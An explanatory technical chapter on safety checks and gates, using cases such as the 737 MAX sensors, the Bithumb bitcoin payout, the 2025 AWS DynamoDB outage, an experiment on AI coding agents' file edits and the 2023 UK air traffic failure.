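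### One sensor, two sensors

A second sensor can help a designer catch wrong readings that are recent and look plausible. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had two sensors for its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. In some conditions, a program called MCAS automatically pushed the nose down when the angle was high, but its original version relied on only one sensor at a time.

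On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed shortly after take-off. Its reading rose to 74.5 degrees in under a second, while the right sensor showed about 15. All 157 people on board died.

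A plausibility check could have caught the Ethiopian fault, because an airliner's angle of attack doesn't swing to 74.5 degrees in a second just after takeoff. It would have helped much less with the Lion Air fault. An offset of 21 degrees turns a normal 5 degrees into 26, which a real stall might produce, and a constant offset never causes a jump. Comparing the two sensors would have revealed both faults.

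Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors, and MCAS does not operate if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees while the flaps are up. The comparison can't identify which sensor is wrong, but that doesn't matter much here because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. A system that needs a correct value to continue needs a third source.

### Two-out-of-three voting

With three sensors, the system can use the value that at least two agree on. For measurements such as level or temperature, it can simply take the middle reading. If three gauges show 6.0, 6.1 and 14.2 metres, the system uses 6.1, and the faulty gauge affects only which of the two good readings it picks.

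Suppose each sensor is wrong 1 per cent of the time and the errors are independent. The vote fails if two or three sensors are wrong together:

*3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03 per cent*

The 3 is the number of possible pairs, the 0.99 is the chance that the remaining sensor is right, and the last term is the chance that all three are wrong. The calculation is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that the wrong sensors agree. If one reads too high and another too low, the middle value is still correct.

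On these figures, voting cuts the error rate by a factor of more than 30. But sensors in the same place often fail for the same reason, such as ice, a shared power supply or a technician who calibrates all three wrongly. Suppose that 5 per cent of each sensor's failures have a cause that affects all three. Then shared causes defeat the vote 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 of the time, or 0.05 per cent. The other failures, which are independent, occur 0.95 per cent of the time in each sensor:

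*0.0005 + 3 × 0.0095² × 0.9905 + 0.0095³ ≈ 0.0008, or 0.08 per cent*

About two-thirds of that total comes from the shared causes, although they make up only a twentieth of each sensor's failures. The same assumptions give these results for other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Wrong value accepted, independent errors | Wrong value accepted, 5% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
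| Two sensors that must agree | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| Two out of three | 0.03% | 0.08% |
| Three out of five | 0.001% | 0.05% |

A system that requires two sensors to agree accepts fewer wrong values than one that uses a vote among three. However, the two sensors disagree about 2 per cent of the time, which leaves the system without a value. This trade-off may be worthwhile for a gate that can refuse safely, but it usually isn't for an aircraft's speed reading.

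Adding more sensors soon stops being worthwhile. Going from three to five almost eliminates independent errors but only reduces the total error rate from 0.08 to 0.05 per cent. Keeping three sensors and reducing the shared fraction from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would reduce the total to 0.04 per cent. Designers can reduce the shared fraction by using sensors that work on different principles, such as a float and a radar gauge, with separate power supplies and different people to calibrate them. The shared fraction is hard to measure, though, and the 5 per cent used here is an assumption.

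An Airbus A320 crashed off Perpignan, France, in November 2008 after a shared failure of this kind. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed the aircraft without properly protecting its angle-of-attack sensors, and water got into two of the three. The water froze in flight and blocked both sensors at similar angles, so their readings agreed. The crew then slowed the aircraft to demonstrate its stall protection, which did not work. They lost control, and all seven people on board died.

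### Comparison with an independent record

Extra sensors of the same kind measure the same quantity in much the same way. Another approach is to compare their readings with a record produced in a different way and check whether both can be true. Many of these comparisons rely on the fact that things don't appear or vanish. If 600 cubic metres of petrol left the pipeline, 600 cubic metres should have arrived in the tank.

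The Washington Metro detected its trains with track circuits, which send an electrical signal along the rails from one end of a section to the other. A train's wheels and axles connect the two rails and stop the signal from reaching the receiver, so the system treats a section with no signal as occupied. Like the mixer's guard switch, this design fails closed when a wire breaks, because the lost signal makes an empty section look occupied.

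On 22 June 2009, a circuit near Fort Totten station failed in the opposite direction. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found that a stray oscillation in the circuit's electronics was producing a signal that the receiver accepted as the real one, so the section registered as empty even when a train was in it. A train stopped there and disappeared from the record. The automatic control system commanded the next train to proceed at up to 55 miles an hour, and the collision killed nine people.

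The circuit had been failing to detect trains since technicians replaced a component five days earlier. Most trains had enough speed to coast through to the next section, where they reappeared. Range and age limits could not have caught this, because "empty" is a normal value for a section of track and the reading was up to date. But the record of the neighbouring sections showed that a train had entered and not left.

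Metro's control centre had software that raised alarms about faulty circuits, but it raised so many that staff routinely dismissed them. After the collision, the NTSB urged Metro to analyse its track data in real time for trains that disappeared from the data, and to issue alerts so that trains would be stopped or slowed. A gate could apply the same rule directly by treating a section of track as occupied until the train appears in the next one.

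### The Bithumb payout

For a financial ledger, the equivalent rule is that assets should not appear from nowhere. On 6 February 2026, the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb credited customers with 620,000 bitcoin it did not have. Exchanges of this type keep customers' coins in their own wallets and record who owns what in an internal database. Most trades change only the database, so its total can come to differ from the number of coins in the wallets.

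Winners of a "random box" promotion at the exchange Bithumb should have shared 620,000 won, a few hundred dollars, according to Financial News' *60 Trillion Won Printed Out of Thin Air* (2026). An employee entered the unit as bitcoin instead of won, and the system accepted a payout of 620,000 bitcoin. The exchange had reported holding 42,794 bitcoin at the end of the previous September, and Digital Today (2026) gave an estimate of about 46,000 for the time of the error, so the payout was 13 or 14 times its holdings.

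Reports differ on how many people received the coins. heise online's *Crypto exchange accidentally gives away $44 billion* says that 695 users each got at least 2,000 bitcoin. That can't be right, because it would require at least 1.39 million bitcoin. The figure of 695 comes from Bithumb's first notice, which gave it as the number of people in the payout. The Asia Business Daily's *They Promised 2,000 Won, but Hundreds of Billions Landed* offers a likely explanation, which is that about 700 people had bought boxes but only about 240 had opened them. *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation* (Lee, 2026) reports 249 recipients, based on data that the financial regulator and the exchanges later gave to a member of parliament. That is about 2,490 bitcoin each, which fits the other figures, so 249 is the number to use.

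Hwang reports in *Bithumb* that the payout went through at 7 p.m. and the exchange noticed the error at about 7.20. It began blocking trades and withdrawals at 7.35 and finished at 7.40. By then customers had sold 1,788 bitcoin, and the price on the exchange had briefly fallen from about 98 million won to 81 million. Bithumb reversed the credits for the other 618,212 bitcoin in its ledger and used its own assets to cover the shortfall. Lee reported that it later paid about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) in compensation.

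A gate with the following precondition would have refused the payout. The exchange may credit a promotional prize only if:

- the asset and its unit match the approved plan for the promotion;
- this prize, added to those already paid, does not exceed the plan's total; and
- after the credit, customers' total balance in that asset will be no greater than the amount in the exchange's wallets, according to a blockchain reading less than five minutes old.

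The check needs to compare units as well as numbers. The plan was for 620,000 won and the employee entered 620,000 bitcoin, so a check that compared only the numbers would have found a match.

The wallet condition would also have refused the payout, since the new total would have been about 666,000 bitcoin against 46,000 in the wallets. The condition has to test the total after the credit, because a rule that no single prize may exceed the exchange's holdings would have allowed every prize of 2,000 bitcoin. Even then, Bithumb's ledger total was usually about 1 per cent below its holdings, so a mistaken credit of up to roughly 460 bitcoin, worth about 45 billion won, could have passed. Checking the credit against the plan would catch that error, but if the plan itself had the wrong unit, only the wallet condition would be left to stop the payout.

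Bithumb once had a different safeguard, a step requiring several approvals, but its chief executive told a parliamentary hearing that it had been left out during a system upgrade, according to Financial News' *‘60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal’ Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (2026). He also said the company had failed to separate the account for promotional payouts, and he agreed that in theory the error could have reached 10 million bitcoin. Upbit, a rival exchange, says it keeps dedicated accounts for promotions and secures the prizes in advance, according to The Asia Business Daily's *How To Prevent a 'Second Bithumb Incident'*. If the system can pay prizes only from such an account, and the account holds 620,000 won and no bitcoin, nothing an employee types can make it pay out bitcoin.

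This kind of mistake was already known from 2018, when an employee of the South Korean broker Samsung Securities entered a dividend as 1,000 shares instead of 1,000 won and created 2.8 billion shares that didn't exist, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades*. Yet when inspectors visited South Korea's five main exchanges after the Bithumb error, four had no automatic check of payouts against the plan, according to *하루 한 번 대사하던 거래소 3곳, 5월까지 5분 단위로* (채, 2026). In April, the Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) included such a check among the measures it set out.

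Bithumb compared its ledger with its wallets only once, on the following day. It found the error sooner because an employee happened to be checking a test account for the promotion, according to The Asia Business Daily's *FSS Concludes Inspection of 'Bithumb Erroneous Payment Incident'*. Upbit had run the same comparison every five minutes since 2022. By October 2026, all five exchanges ran it at least that often, and Bithumb ran it every two minutes, according to 임 (2026), in *'비트코인 오지급' 막는다…5대 거래소 잔고대사 모두 '5분 이내'로 축소*.

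A two-minute comparison would probably have exposed the error by 7.02 p.m., before the price fell at about 7.30. It would not have prevented the payout, because the coins would already have been in customers' accounts. The wallet condition uses the same two totals but checks them before the credit takes effect.

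## Checking at the moment the action takes effect

A wallet condition like the one that would have stopped Bithumb's payout can still fail if two payouts happen at once. Suppose the wallets hold 100 bitcoin more than the total of customers' balances, and the system handles two prizes of 80 bitcoin at the same moment. For each prize, a program reads the total, finds that 80 bitcoin will fit and writes the credit. Both checks were correct when the programs made them, but customers' balances now exceed the wallets' holdings by 60 bitcoin.

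Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The obvious remedy is to check later, just before acting, and it does help. If the fact changes at random, the chance that a check goes stale is roughly:

*chance = how often the fact changes × time between check and action*

Suppose the stock of a product changes once an hour on average, and a program takes two seconds to go from check to action. The chance that the stock changes in those two seconds is 2 in 3,600, or about 0.06 per cent, but a program that acts 10,000 times a day will act on a stale check five or six times a day. The formula also depends on the length of the gap between check and action, which can suddenly become much longer than usual.

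### The AWS outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, a stale check cut off access to DynamoDB, a database service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), in northern Virginia. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, and the disruption lasted more than 14 hours. Signal stopped working, and Slack and Zoom had problems, as Gergely reported in *What caused the large AWS outage?*

Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which turns a name into the numeric address of a machine. In each region, DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers that share out incoming requests, so software constantly updates the address records. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two components, a planner and an enactor. The planner regularly writes a new plan listing the load balancers and how much traffic each should get. An enactor copies the plan into Route 53, AWS's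 DNS service. Three enactors run independently in separate locations, so the updates continue if one fails.

Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, later explained the failure in a conference talk, which Kazuya posted as a transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. With the plan numbers that Howard made up for illustration, the sequence was:

1. One enactor picked up plan 110 and checked, once, that it was newer than the plan in force. It was, so the enactor began updating DynamoDB's various names one by one.
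2. The enactor needed a lock for each name, and other enactors kept getting there first. It waited after each failed attempt, while the planner produced many newer plans.
3. A faster enactor applied plan 145 to every name and then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. The delayed enactor finally got the lock for DynamoDB's main name and replaced plan 145 with plan 110. It did not repeat its check.
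5. The clean-up deleted plan 110 because of its age, and every address for the main name disappeared.

A program that looked up the name got no error message, only an answer with no addresses in it.

The next plan should have repaired the record quickly, but each update also saved a pointer to the plan it was replacing, so that operators could go back to it. Plan 110 was gone, so there was nothing to point to, and the code couldn't handle that. Route 53 makes either all the changes in a batch or none, so the new addresses weren't saved either. AWS's engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12.38 a.m. and had restored the records by 2.25 a.m., but other services took until the afternoon to recover.

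The lock worked correctly. It was a text record in Route 53 naming the enactor that held it, and an update went through only if the record was unchanged. The delayed enactor held the lock when it wrote plan 110, but the lock only confirmed which enactor was writing, not whether its plan was still the newest. According to Howard, the team had expected an older plan to replace a newer one occasionally, and thought this harmless because the next update would correct it. They had not imagined a plan so old that the clean-up would delete it.

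After the outage, AWS built a formal model of the system, a mathematical description that a computer can check. The flaw turned out to come from later changes rather than the original design, according to Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025).

Outsiders reproduced the flaw with much smaller models. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, used a program that tries every possible order of the enactors' steps. In the order that fails, one enactor applies plan 4, and its clean-up deletes plans 1 and 2 but keeps plan 3 because it is too recent. The other enactor then applies plan 3, and the clean-up resumes and deletes plan 3 while customers are using it. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) started from a version in which an enactor received a plan, applied it and cleaned up in one uninterrupted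 step. The flaw could not occur in that version, but it appeared when the model split the work into three steps.

### Compare-and-swap

Most remedies therefore make the check and the write a single step, so that nothing can happen between them. Such a step is atomic. The usual method is compare-and-swap with a version number:

1. Read the record and its version number, say 7.
2. Check the precondition against that record.
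3. Send the change, with the instruction to write it only if the version is still 7.
4. The database compares the numbers. If they match, it writes the change and raises the version to 8, all in one atomic step. Otherwise it refuses.
5. After a refusal, start again from step 1.

In the example of the two bitcoin prizes, both programs read version 7 and find room for 80 bitcoin. The database accepts one credit and refuses the other. The program whose credit was refused rereads the record, finds room for only 20 bitcoin and stops.

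Comparing version numbers is safer than comparing values, because a balance can fall from $100 to $50 and return to $100 between two readings. But the version number must cover everything the precondition depends on. If each customer's balance has its own version number, prizes for two different customers change different records, so the writes don't conflict and can together push the total over the limit. The exchange needs one version number for the total. Every bitcoin credit must then update the same record, so simultaneous credits will conflict.

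### Conditional web requests

The web has a standard form of compare-and-swap. The server sends each document with an ETag, a short label that changes when the document does. A client that wants to change the document sends the label back in an If-Match header. If the label is out of date, the server refuses the change with the code 412, "Precondition Failed". Fielding and Reschke (2014), in *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)*, write that such conditions can be used to prevent the "lost update" problem, in which one client overwrites another's work.

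Some important systems were late to support conditions. In August 2024, S3, AWS's main storage service, added an option that lets a write succeed only if no file of that name exists, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports conditional writes* (2024). If several clients try to create the same file at once, the first write to finish succeeds and the rest get a 412 error, according to AWS's *How to prevent object overwrites with conditional writes*. S3 now also accepts If-Match for changes to existing files.

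The method has three weak points, and the simplest is that a client can leave the condition out. GIG Cymru's *concurrency control*, a standard from the Welsh health service, requires servers to refuse any such request with the code 428, "Precondition Required".

A server may also ignore the condition and write the change anyway, which makes the gate fail-open. On the mailing list of the group that maintains the web standard, Kistler (2025) asked whether only servers that had chosen to support If-Match were required to check it, and Thomson (2025) agreed that this was so. A developer can test a server by sending a deliberately wrong label. If the change goes through, the server is ignoring the condition.

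Finally, the client can mishandle the refusal. http.dev's *If-Match* says the client should fetch the current document, reapply its own change and submit the result with the new label. If a program fetched only the new label and attached it to the old content, the labels would match and the server would accept a write that erased the other client's work. For a conflict during an upload, AWS's *ifMatch* advises fetching the label and retrying, which is safe only if the program also checks what has changed.

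### Locks that expire

A program may lock a file while it works through a job with several steps. A lock with no time limit would last forever if the program crashed, so programs usually take a lease, which is a lock that expires after a set time.

In a critique of a locking algorithm called Redlock, Kleppmann (2016) describes how a lease can fail. A program gets the lease and then freezes, perhaps because its memory manager has paused it to free up space. These pauses have sometimes lasted several minutes. The lease expires and another program gets it. The first program then resumes without detecting the pause and writes to the file, even though it no longer holds the lease.

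Checking the expiry time just before writing doesn't solve this, because the program can freeze between the check and the write. The network can also delay the write. In one incident at GitHub, it delayed data for about 90 seconds.

Kleppmann's solution is a fencing token, a number that rises each time a program acquires the lease:

1. Program A gets the lease with token 33 and freezes. Its lease expires.
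2. Program B gets the lease with token 34 and writes to the file. The storage system records 34 as the highest token so far.
3. Program A wakes up and sends its write with token 33.
4. The storage system refuses the write because 33 is lower than 34.

The storage system has to do the checking, since program A still acts as if it holds the lease. The developers of etcd, a system that programs use for such locks, likewise warn that the shared resource needs to validate each request. A lock product that issues tokens, such as Hazelcast's, is not enough unless the storage system checks those tokens.

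Kleppmann recommends sending the token with every access to the file, including reads. Suppose program B reads the file without sending its token, 34. Program A's late write then arrives before B's, and the storage system accepts it because it has not received token 34. B's write then overwrites A's change. If B had sent its token when reading, the storage system would have refused A's write.

Expiry times also need to account for outages. AWS uses leases to manage the physical servers behind EC2, its service for renting computers. The leases gradually expired while DynamoDB was down, and EC2 would not start new machines on a server without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, the management software had so many leases to renew that its attempts timed out before they could finish, and it queued more. Engineers had to limit the incoming work and restart parts of the system, and they restored the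 last leases at 5.28 a.m., three hours after DynamoDB recovered.

### Replaying the outage with a version check

AWS could have built a version check from parts it already had. For each name, Route 53 could also have stored a text record with the number of the plan in force. Every update would first delete the number that the enactor had read, then create the new one. Route 53 rejects a whole batch if a record to be deleted doesn't match the description in the request, and the lock relied on this behavior.

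In the replay, the delayed enactor reads 109 from the record and prepares to install plan 110. While the delayed enactor waits for the lock, the faster one installs plan 145, changing the record to 145. The delayed enactor then gets the lock and sends a batch to delete 109, create 110 and switch the name to plan 110. Route 53 rejects the whole batch because there is no 109 to delete. The enactor reads the record again, finds 145 and abandons its plan. The clean-up then deletes plan 110, which no customer is using, and DynamoDB stays up.

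The version check stops the old plan from overwriting the new one, which alone would have prevented this outage, but it would not have made the clean-up safe. Suppose plan 145 is faulty and an operator uses an override to go back to plan 110. The clean-up still treats 145 as current and deletes 110. The batch that deletes a plan needs its own condition that the plan is not in force. Younas tested directly whether a plan in force could be deleted, and in his model it was, in essentially the same way as before.

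Without an override, a rule that accepts only newer plans would wrongly block the operator's return to plan 110 when the operator urgently needs it. Publishing the contents of plan 110 again as plan 146 is neater than using an override. It restores the old addresses, and the clean-up won't delete them because plan 146 is new.

The check also doesn't fix the code that could not recover from a missing plan. If the planner mistakenly produced a plan with no addresses, that plan would have the highest number and pass the check. Catching this error requires a range check, such as a minimum number of load balancers.

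### Railway interlocking

A designer can stop the checked fact from changing instead of checking it again at the last moment. Railway interlocking works this way. The first mechanical version dates from 1843, at Bricklayers Arms Junction in London.

The fact that matters at a junction is the position of the points, the movable rails that send a train one way or the other. A train can derail if they move beneath it. When a signaller requests a route, the interlocking works in this order:

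1. It refuses the request if the route conflicts with another one in use.
2. It moves the points and locks them in position.
3. It waits for detectors on the points to confirm that they have reached that position.
4. It clears the signal for the train to proceed.
5. It keeps the points locked until the train has passed.

In older, mechanical railway interlockings, the signaller's levers slide steel bars that block one another, so a lever that would set up a conflict can't move. Later interlockings do the same job with relays or software. Many release a long route one section at a time as the train clears it, so other trains can use the junction sooner.

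Cancelling a route is difficult because an approaching train may already be too close to stop when the signaller turns the signal back to red. The interlocking therefore keeps the points locked for long enough that the train would have stopped. A train travelling at 30 metres a second and slowing by 0.5 metres a second every second takes 60 seconds and 900 metres to stop, so the delay for that train has to be more than a minute to allow for the driver's reaction time.

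A lease runs out whether or not its holder has finished, whereas railway points normally stay locked until the train has gone. Keeping the points locked is much safer, but it relies on the record of where the train is. A track circuit like the one near Fort Totten, which registered an occupied section as empty, could release the points too early. If the circuit instead registers an empty section as occupied, the points stay locked and trains have to wait.

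### Edits to a file that has changed

AI agents that write software often work on files that people and other programs are changing too. An agent might read a file, decide to replace lines 40 to 52, and send the edit. If someone has added a line near the top in the meantime, the edit replaces the wrong lines, and nothing reports an error.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how often this happens with different ways of specifying an edit's location. The experiment, which accompanies a similar one on shell commands, used 640 edits to 224 real Python files. Althoubi first wrote out the correct result of each edit and counted any other result as an error. To imitate changes that can happen between reading a file and editing it, Althoubi then added or removed lines above the target or altered the indentation before applying the edits.

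| How the edit gives its location | Applied correctly | Silently misapplied |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Quoted code, exact match | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted code, ignoring spaces | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quoted code, approximate match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Standard "diff" format, with surrounding lines | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |

A shift of one line was enough to produce the 99.1 per cent. Naming the function to replace was unreliable even in files that hadn't changed. In 12.7 per cent of cases, the edit went to a different function with the same name.

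The quoted code is a precondition, so the edit may go ahead only if that code is still there. The zeros also depend on refusing an edit when the code appears more than once. When Althoubi let the program take the first match instead, 2.0 per cent of the exact-match edits went silently wrong.

Exact matching produces many false blocks. In the changed files, it refused 82.4 per cent of edits, all of them valid, and matching that ignored spaces refused 42.9 per cent. In unchanged files, both methods applied every edit. Approximate matching seems a good compromise for edits to one place in a file. When an edit covers several places, the quoted passages are shorter and easier to confuse, and the share of silent errors rises to 39 per cent.

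Althoubi also built a stricter program, Robust-Apply. It rejects quotations that are too short, then looks for a single exact match and, failing that, a single match ignoring spaces. If both searches fail, it accepts an approximate match only if its similarity is at least 0.90 and exceeds the next best candidate's by at least 0.20. Robust-Apply made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51 per cent of the single edits to changed files, compared with 98 per cent for approximate matching.

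Refusing half the edits is probably less harmful than it sounds, because an agent that gets a refusal can read the file again and send a new edit, while a silent error may go unnoticed for weeks. However, Althoubi did not measure how often agents recover this way. He also deliberately changed the files, so the figures show how well each method handles a change but not how often files change during real work.

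A version check on the whole file would be stricter still, refusing every edit to a changed file even if the change was a spelling correction 500 lines away. Checking only the quoted code allows edits despite unrelated changes, but it can miss related ones. If a colleague has renamed a variable elsewhere in the file, an edit that uses the old name can pass this check and still break the program.

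A match can also become outdated before the program saves its edit. A program that finds the quoted code, edits it and saves the whole file will erase any changes someone else saved in the meantime. It should save only if the file is still the version it searched, and otherwise search again.

### When the check and the action can't be one step

Compare-and-swap works when the same system holds the record and carries out the action. It can't enforce Bithumb's wallet condition, because the coins are on a blockchain and the balances are in the exchange's own database. No single step covers both, so coins could leave the wallets just after the program reads the total. The exchange can prevent this as a railway would, by keeping the prize coins in a dedicated account like Upbit's and blocking withdrawals from it for any other purpose. This works only if every program that can move the coins enforces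 the block.

A trader can't stop a share price from changing, but can pass the condition to the system that carries out the action. A program that sees a price of $10 and sends an order to buy at any price may pay $12. If it instead sends an order to buy at no more than $10, the exchange checks the price against that limit at the moment of the trade. Such an option is worth looking for before building a more elaborate gate, though many systems don't offer one. For example, a bank that receives a payment instruction usually can't check whether the supplier has cancelled the invoice.

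Physical actions take time, so even a perfect check at the start can be out of date before the action ends. The mixer's guard switch therefore checks continuously, and the petrol tank's interlock acts while there is still room in the tank. The first method depends on knowing that the machine can stop, and the second on knowing that there is a limit to how fast the petrol can rise.

A program that sends an email can check the customer's order a millisecond before sending, but it can't recall the message if the order changes a millisecond later. The designer can have the program hold each message for ten minutes and check the order again before releasing it, so that a cancellation during the wait stops the message. The order could still change between the final check and the release, but for most emails that risk is acceptable.

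## Choosing what happens when the check fails

Suppose the ten minutes are up and the program can't reach the order database to make its final check. It can discard the email, keep holding it, send a version without the order details, pass it to an employee, or send it unchanged. Any gate has the same five options when its check fails or can't run. When the gate controls a machine or a vehicle, the wrong choice can do more harm than the blocked action would have done.

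| Option | What the process must be like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse and stop | It can rest safely for as long as necessary, and the equipment that stops it still works | The mixer's motor loses power |
| Refuse and hold the last safe condition | It drifts slowly, and someone can restore the check before it reaches a limit | A greenhouse heater keeps its last setting when the thermometer fails |
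| Continue with reduced function | It can run more slowly or with fewer features, without using the doubtful record | A train moves slowly enough to stop for anything the driver sees |
| Hand over to a person | It stays stable while the person works out what is wrong, and the person has the information and practice to take over | An operator takes charge of a slow-filling tank |
| Allow | Refusing would do more harm than acting on a wrong record | A security door unlocks during a fire |

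Holding needs a time limit, which the designer can estimate:

*holding time = distance to the unsafe limit / fastest drift*

If the greenhouse is at 20 degrees, the plants suffer below 8, and the air cools by at most 3 degrees an hour with the heater at its last setting, someone has four hours to replace the thermometer. After that the system needs another option, so designers often give it several to try in order.

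### A threshold for refusing

Whether to refuse or allow an action depends on how likely the record is to be wrong and how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose a company's payment program is about to send $1 million to a supplier. If a fraudster has changed the bank details on record and the program sends the payment, the company loses the money. If the program refuses a sound payment, the company pays a $1,000 late fee.

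Let *p* be the chance that the recorded state is wrong, *H* the harm of acting on it when it is, and *C* the cost of a false block. On average:

*cost of allowing = p × H*

*cost of refusing = (1 − p) × C*

Refusing is cheaper when *pH* is greater than *(1 − p)C*. Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p(C + H) > C*, so the program should refuse when:

*p > C / (C + H)*

With *H* at $1,000,000 and *C* at $1,000, the threshold is 1,000 / 1,001,000, or about 0.1 per cent. The program should refuse even if the details are 99.8 per cent likely to be right.

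The formula assumes that refusing a bad payment costs nothing. If the company pays the $1,000 whether the refused payment was good or bad, the threshold is *C / H*, which is almost the same here. The two versions differ a lot only when *C* is close to *H* or larger. For the security door in a fire, *C* is people's lives and *H* is a possible burglary, so the threshold is close to 100 per cent and the door should open.

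The value of *p* depends on the result of the check. Suppose 0.01 per cent of payments have wrong bank details. If the check shows that the details have changed since last month, *p* might rise to 0.5 per cent, and the program should refuse the payment. If last month's details are unavailable because a database is down, the check provides no information about this payment, so *p* is still 0.01 per cent. That is below the threshold, and allowing the payment costs $100 on average, against about $1,000 for refusing it. The same gate should therefore fail closed when it finds a mismatch and fail open when the database is down.

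That reasoning fails if whatever stopped the check also makes the record less reliable. For example, a fraudster who can take the database down will do it just before the false payment is due.

### What the rule leaves out

Nobody knows *p* exactly. If estimates of 0.01 and 1 per cent seem equally good, their average is about 0.5 per cent, and the program should refuse. The higher estimate mostly determines the average, so when *H* is much larger than *C*, doubt about *p* usually favours refusing.

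It is also worth finding out more when a payment is in doubt. If the chance of fraud is 0.5 per cent, allowing the payment costs $5,000 on average and refusing it costs $995. Suppose an employee can phone the supplier at a cost of $20, and the call catches nine out of ten frauds without stopping any legitimate payments. The average cost falls to $520, which is the $20 call plus a 0.05 per cent chance of losing $1 million. This handover to a person saves money because the payment can wait and the supplier knows the right details.

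The rule also treats each refusal as a separate event with a fixed cost. One late payment may cost $1,000, but 500 late payments on the same day could leave suppliers unable to pay their own staff. If one fault can trigger many refusals, the designer should work out *C* for all of them together.

Finally, a gate set by the rule can be wrong nearly every time it refuses. When *p* is 0.5 per cent, 199 refusals out of 200 are false blocks. Employees may then learn to enter each changed account as a new supplier, which the check doesn't cover. The company would pay for the false blocks and still lose money to the frauds.

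### Fail-closed: the UK air traffic failure of August 2023

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, one flight plan stopped the automatic processing of flight plans for UK airspace. The system belonged to NATS (En Route) Plc, the company that controls flights over the UK. The system's primary and backup computers were in separate rooms and had separate power supplies, but they ran identical software.

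The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, and the airline had filed it correctly. The software's job was to find the part of the route in UK airspace and pass it to the controllers. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) sets out what happened:

1. The primary computer found where the aircraft would enter UK airspace and looked for the point where it would leave.
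2. It rejected two candidates because they weren't in the airline's original plan. Eurocontrol, the European body that distributes flight plans, had added them later.
3. The next candidate was Deauville in France, with the code DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
4. The software accepted the match, so the aircraft appeared to leave UK airspace long before entering it.
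5. The software classed this as a critical error, and the primary computer disconnected itself so that it couldn't send corrupt data to controllers.
6. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too.

All this took about 20 seconds. Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand and could process only about 60 an hour, compared with 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour.

Controllers could keep working because their own system stored four hours of flight data. That data goes out of date as aircraft change speed or route, so staff used the manual terminals mainly to update flights already in the air. NATS estimated that after about two hours staff would be unable to enter changes fast enough to keep up. It limited UK traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11 a.m., 60 from 12.20 p.m. and 30 from 1 p.m., and lifted the last limits at 6.03 p.m.

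This worked as a safety measure. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result of the failure, but the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had flights cancelled, about 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. Some didn't finish their journeys until the following weekend. The review put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

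The software correctly rejected the route it had worked out, because no aircraft can leave a country before entering it. It caused harm by also rejecting every other flight plan. NATS argued that the software couldn't determine whether the fault affected one plan or many, so stopping and raising an alarm was the safest choice.

The threshold rule helps to test that argument. Suppose that sending corrupt routes to controllers could cause £1 billion of harm, a figure invented for this example. If stopping everything costs £75 million, it is worth doing only if the chance of widespread corruption is above 7.5 per cent. If setting one plan aside costs £50,000, it is worth doing when the chance that this plan is wrong is above 0.005 per cent. The chance that the Los Angeles plan was wrong was far above that threshold. The system had already processed more than 15 million plans without this fault,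 so the chance of widespread corruption was probably far below 7.5 per cent. However, NATS didn't know the £75 million figure in advance and may have expected a restart to take minutes.

The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, had a better objection to setting plans aside. Later messages about a flight amend earlier ones, so losing one can corrupt the rest. A system could handle this by holding every message about the affected flight while a person enters the plan by hand, but it could stop completely if several more impossible routes arrived. The review panel discussed the design at length with NATS and still concluded that the system should have quarantined the plan or done something similar. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the backup should not have received a plan that had just stopped the primary.

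A safe state is much more disruptive than its design suggests if engineers can't get the system out of it. Restarting the NATS system didn't help because the message switch that fed it removed a plan only after the system had finished processing it. The Los Angeles plan therefore stayed at the front of the queue and stopped the system again after every reconnection. The engineer who could do a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. NATS didn't contact the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, for more than four hours, and the company then found the solution within about 30 minutes.

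The panel made 34 recommendations. For NATS, they included:

- reviewing its fallback arrangements so that as many flights as possible can continue;
- matching the engineers on site to the amount of air traffic;
- reviewing how it checks software, since its own specification had covered duplicate waypoints but the manufacturer left out the code;
- explaining which of its systems have different software in the backup, and which don't; and
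- warning airlines and airports earlier, with frequent updates.

The panel also wanted the whole industry to rehearse major failures regularly. It asked the Civil Aviation Authority, when choosing which systems to audit, to consider how much capacity a fallback mode would leave. The authority had audited none of the upgrades to this system, partly because it thought a failure would have little effect on safety. Many of the other recommendations concerned passengers, including stronger powers to enforce their rights and better information and support at airports.

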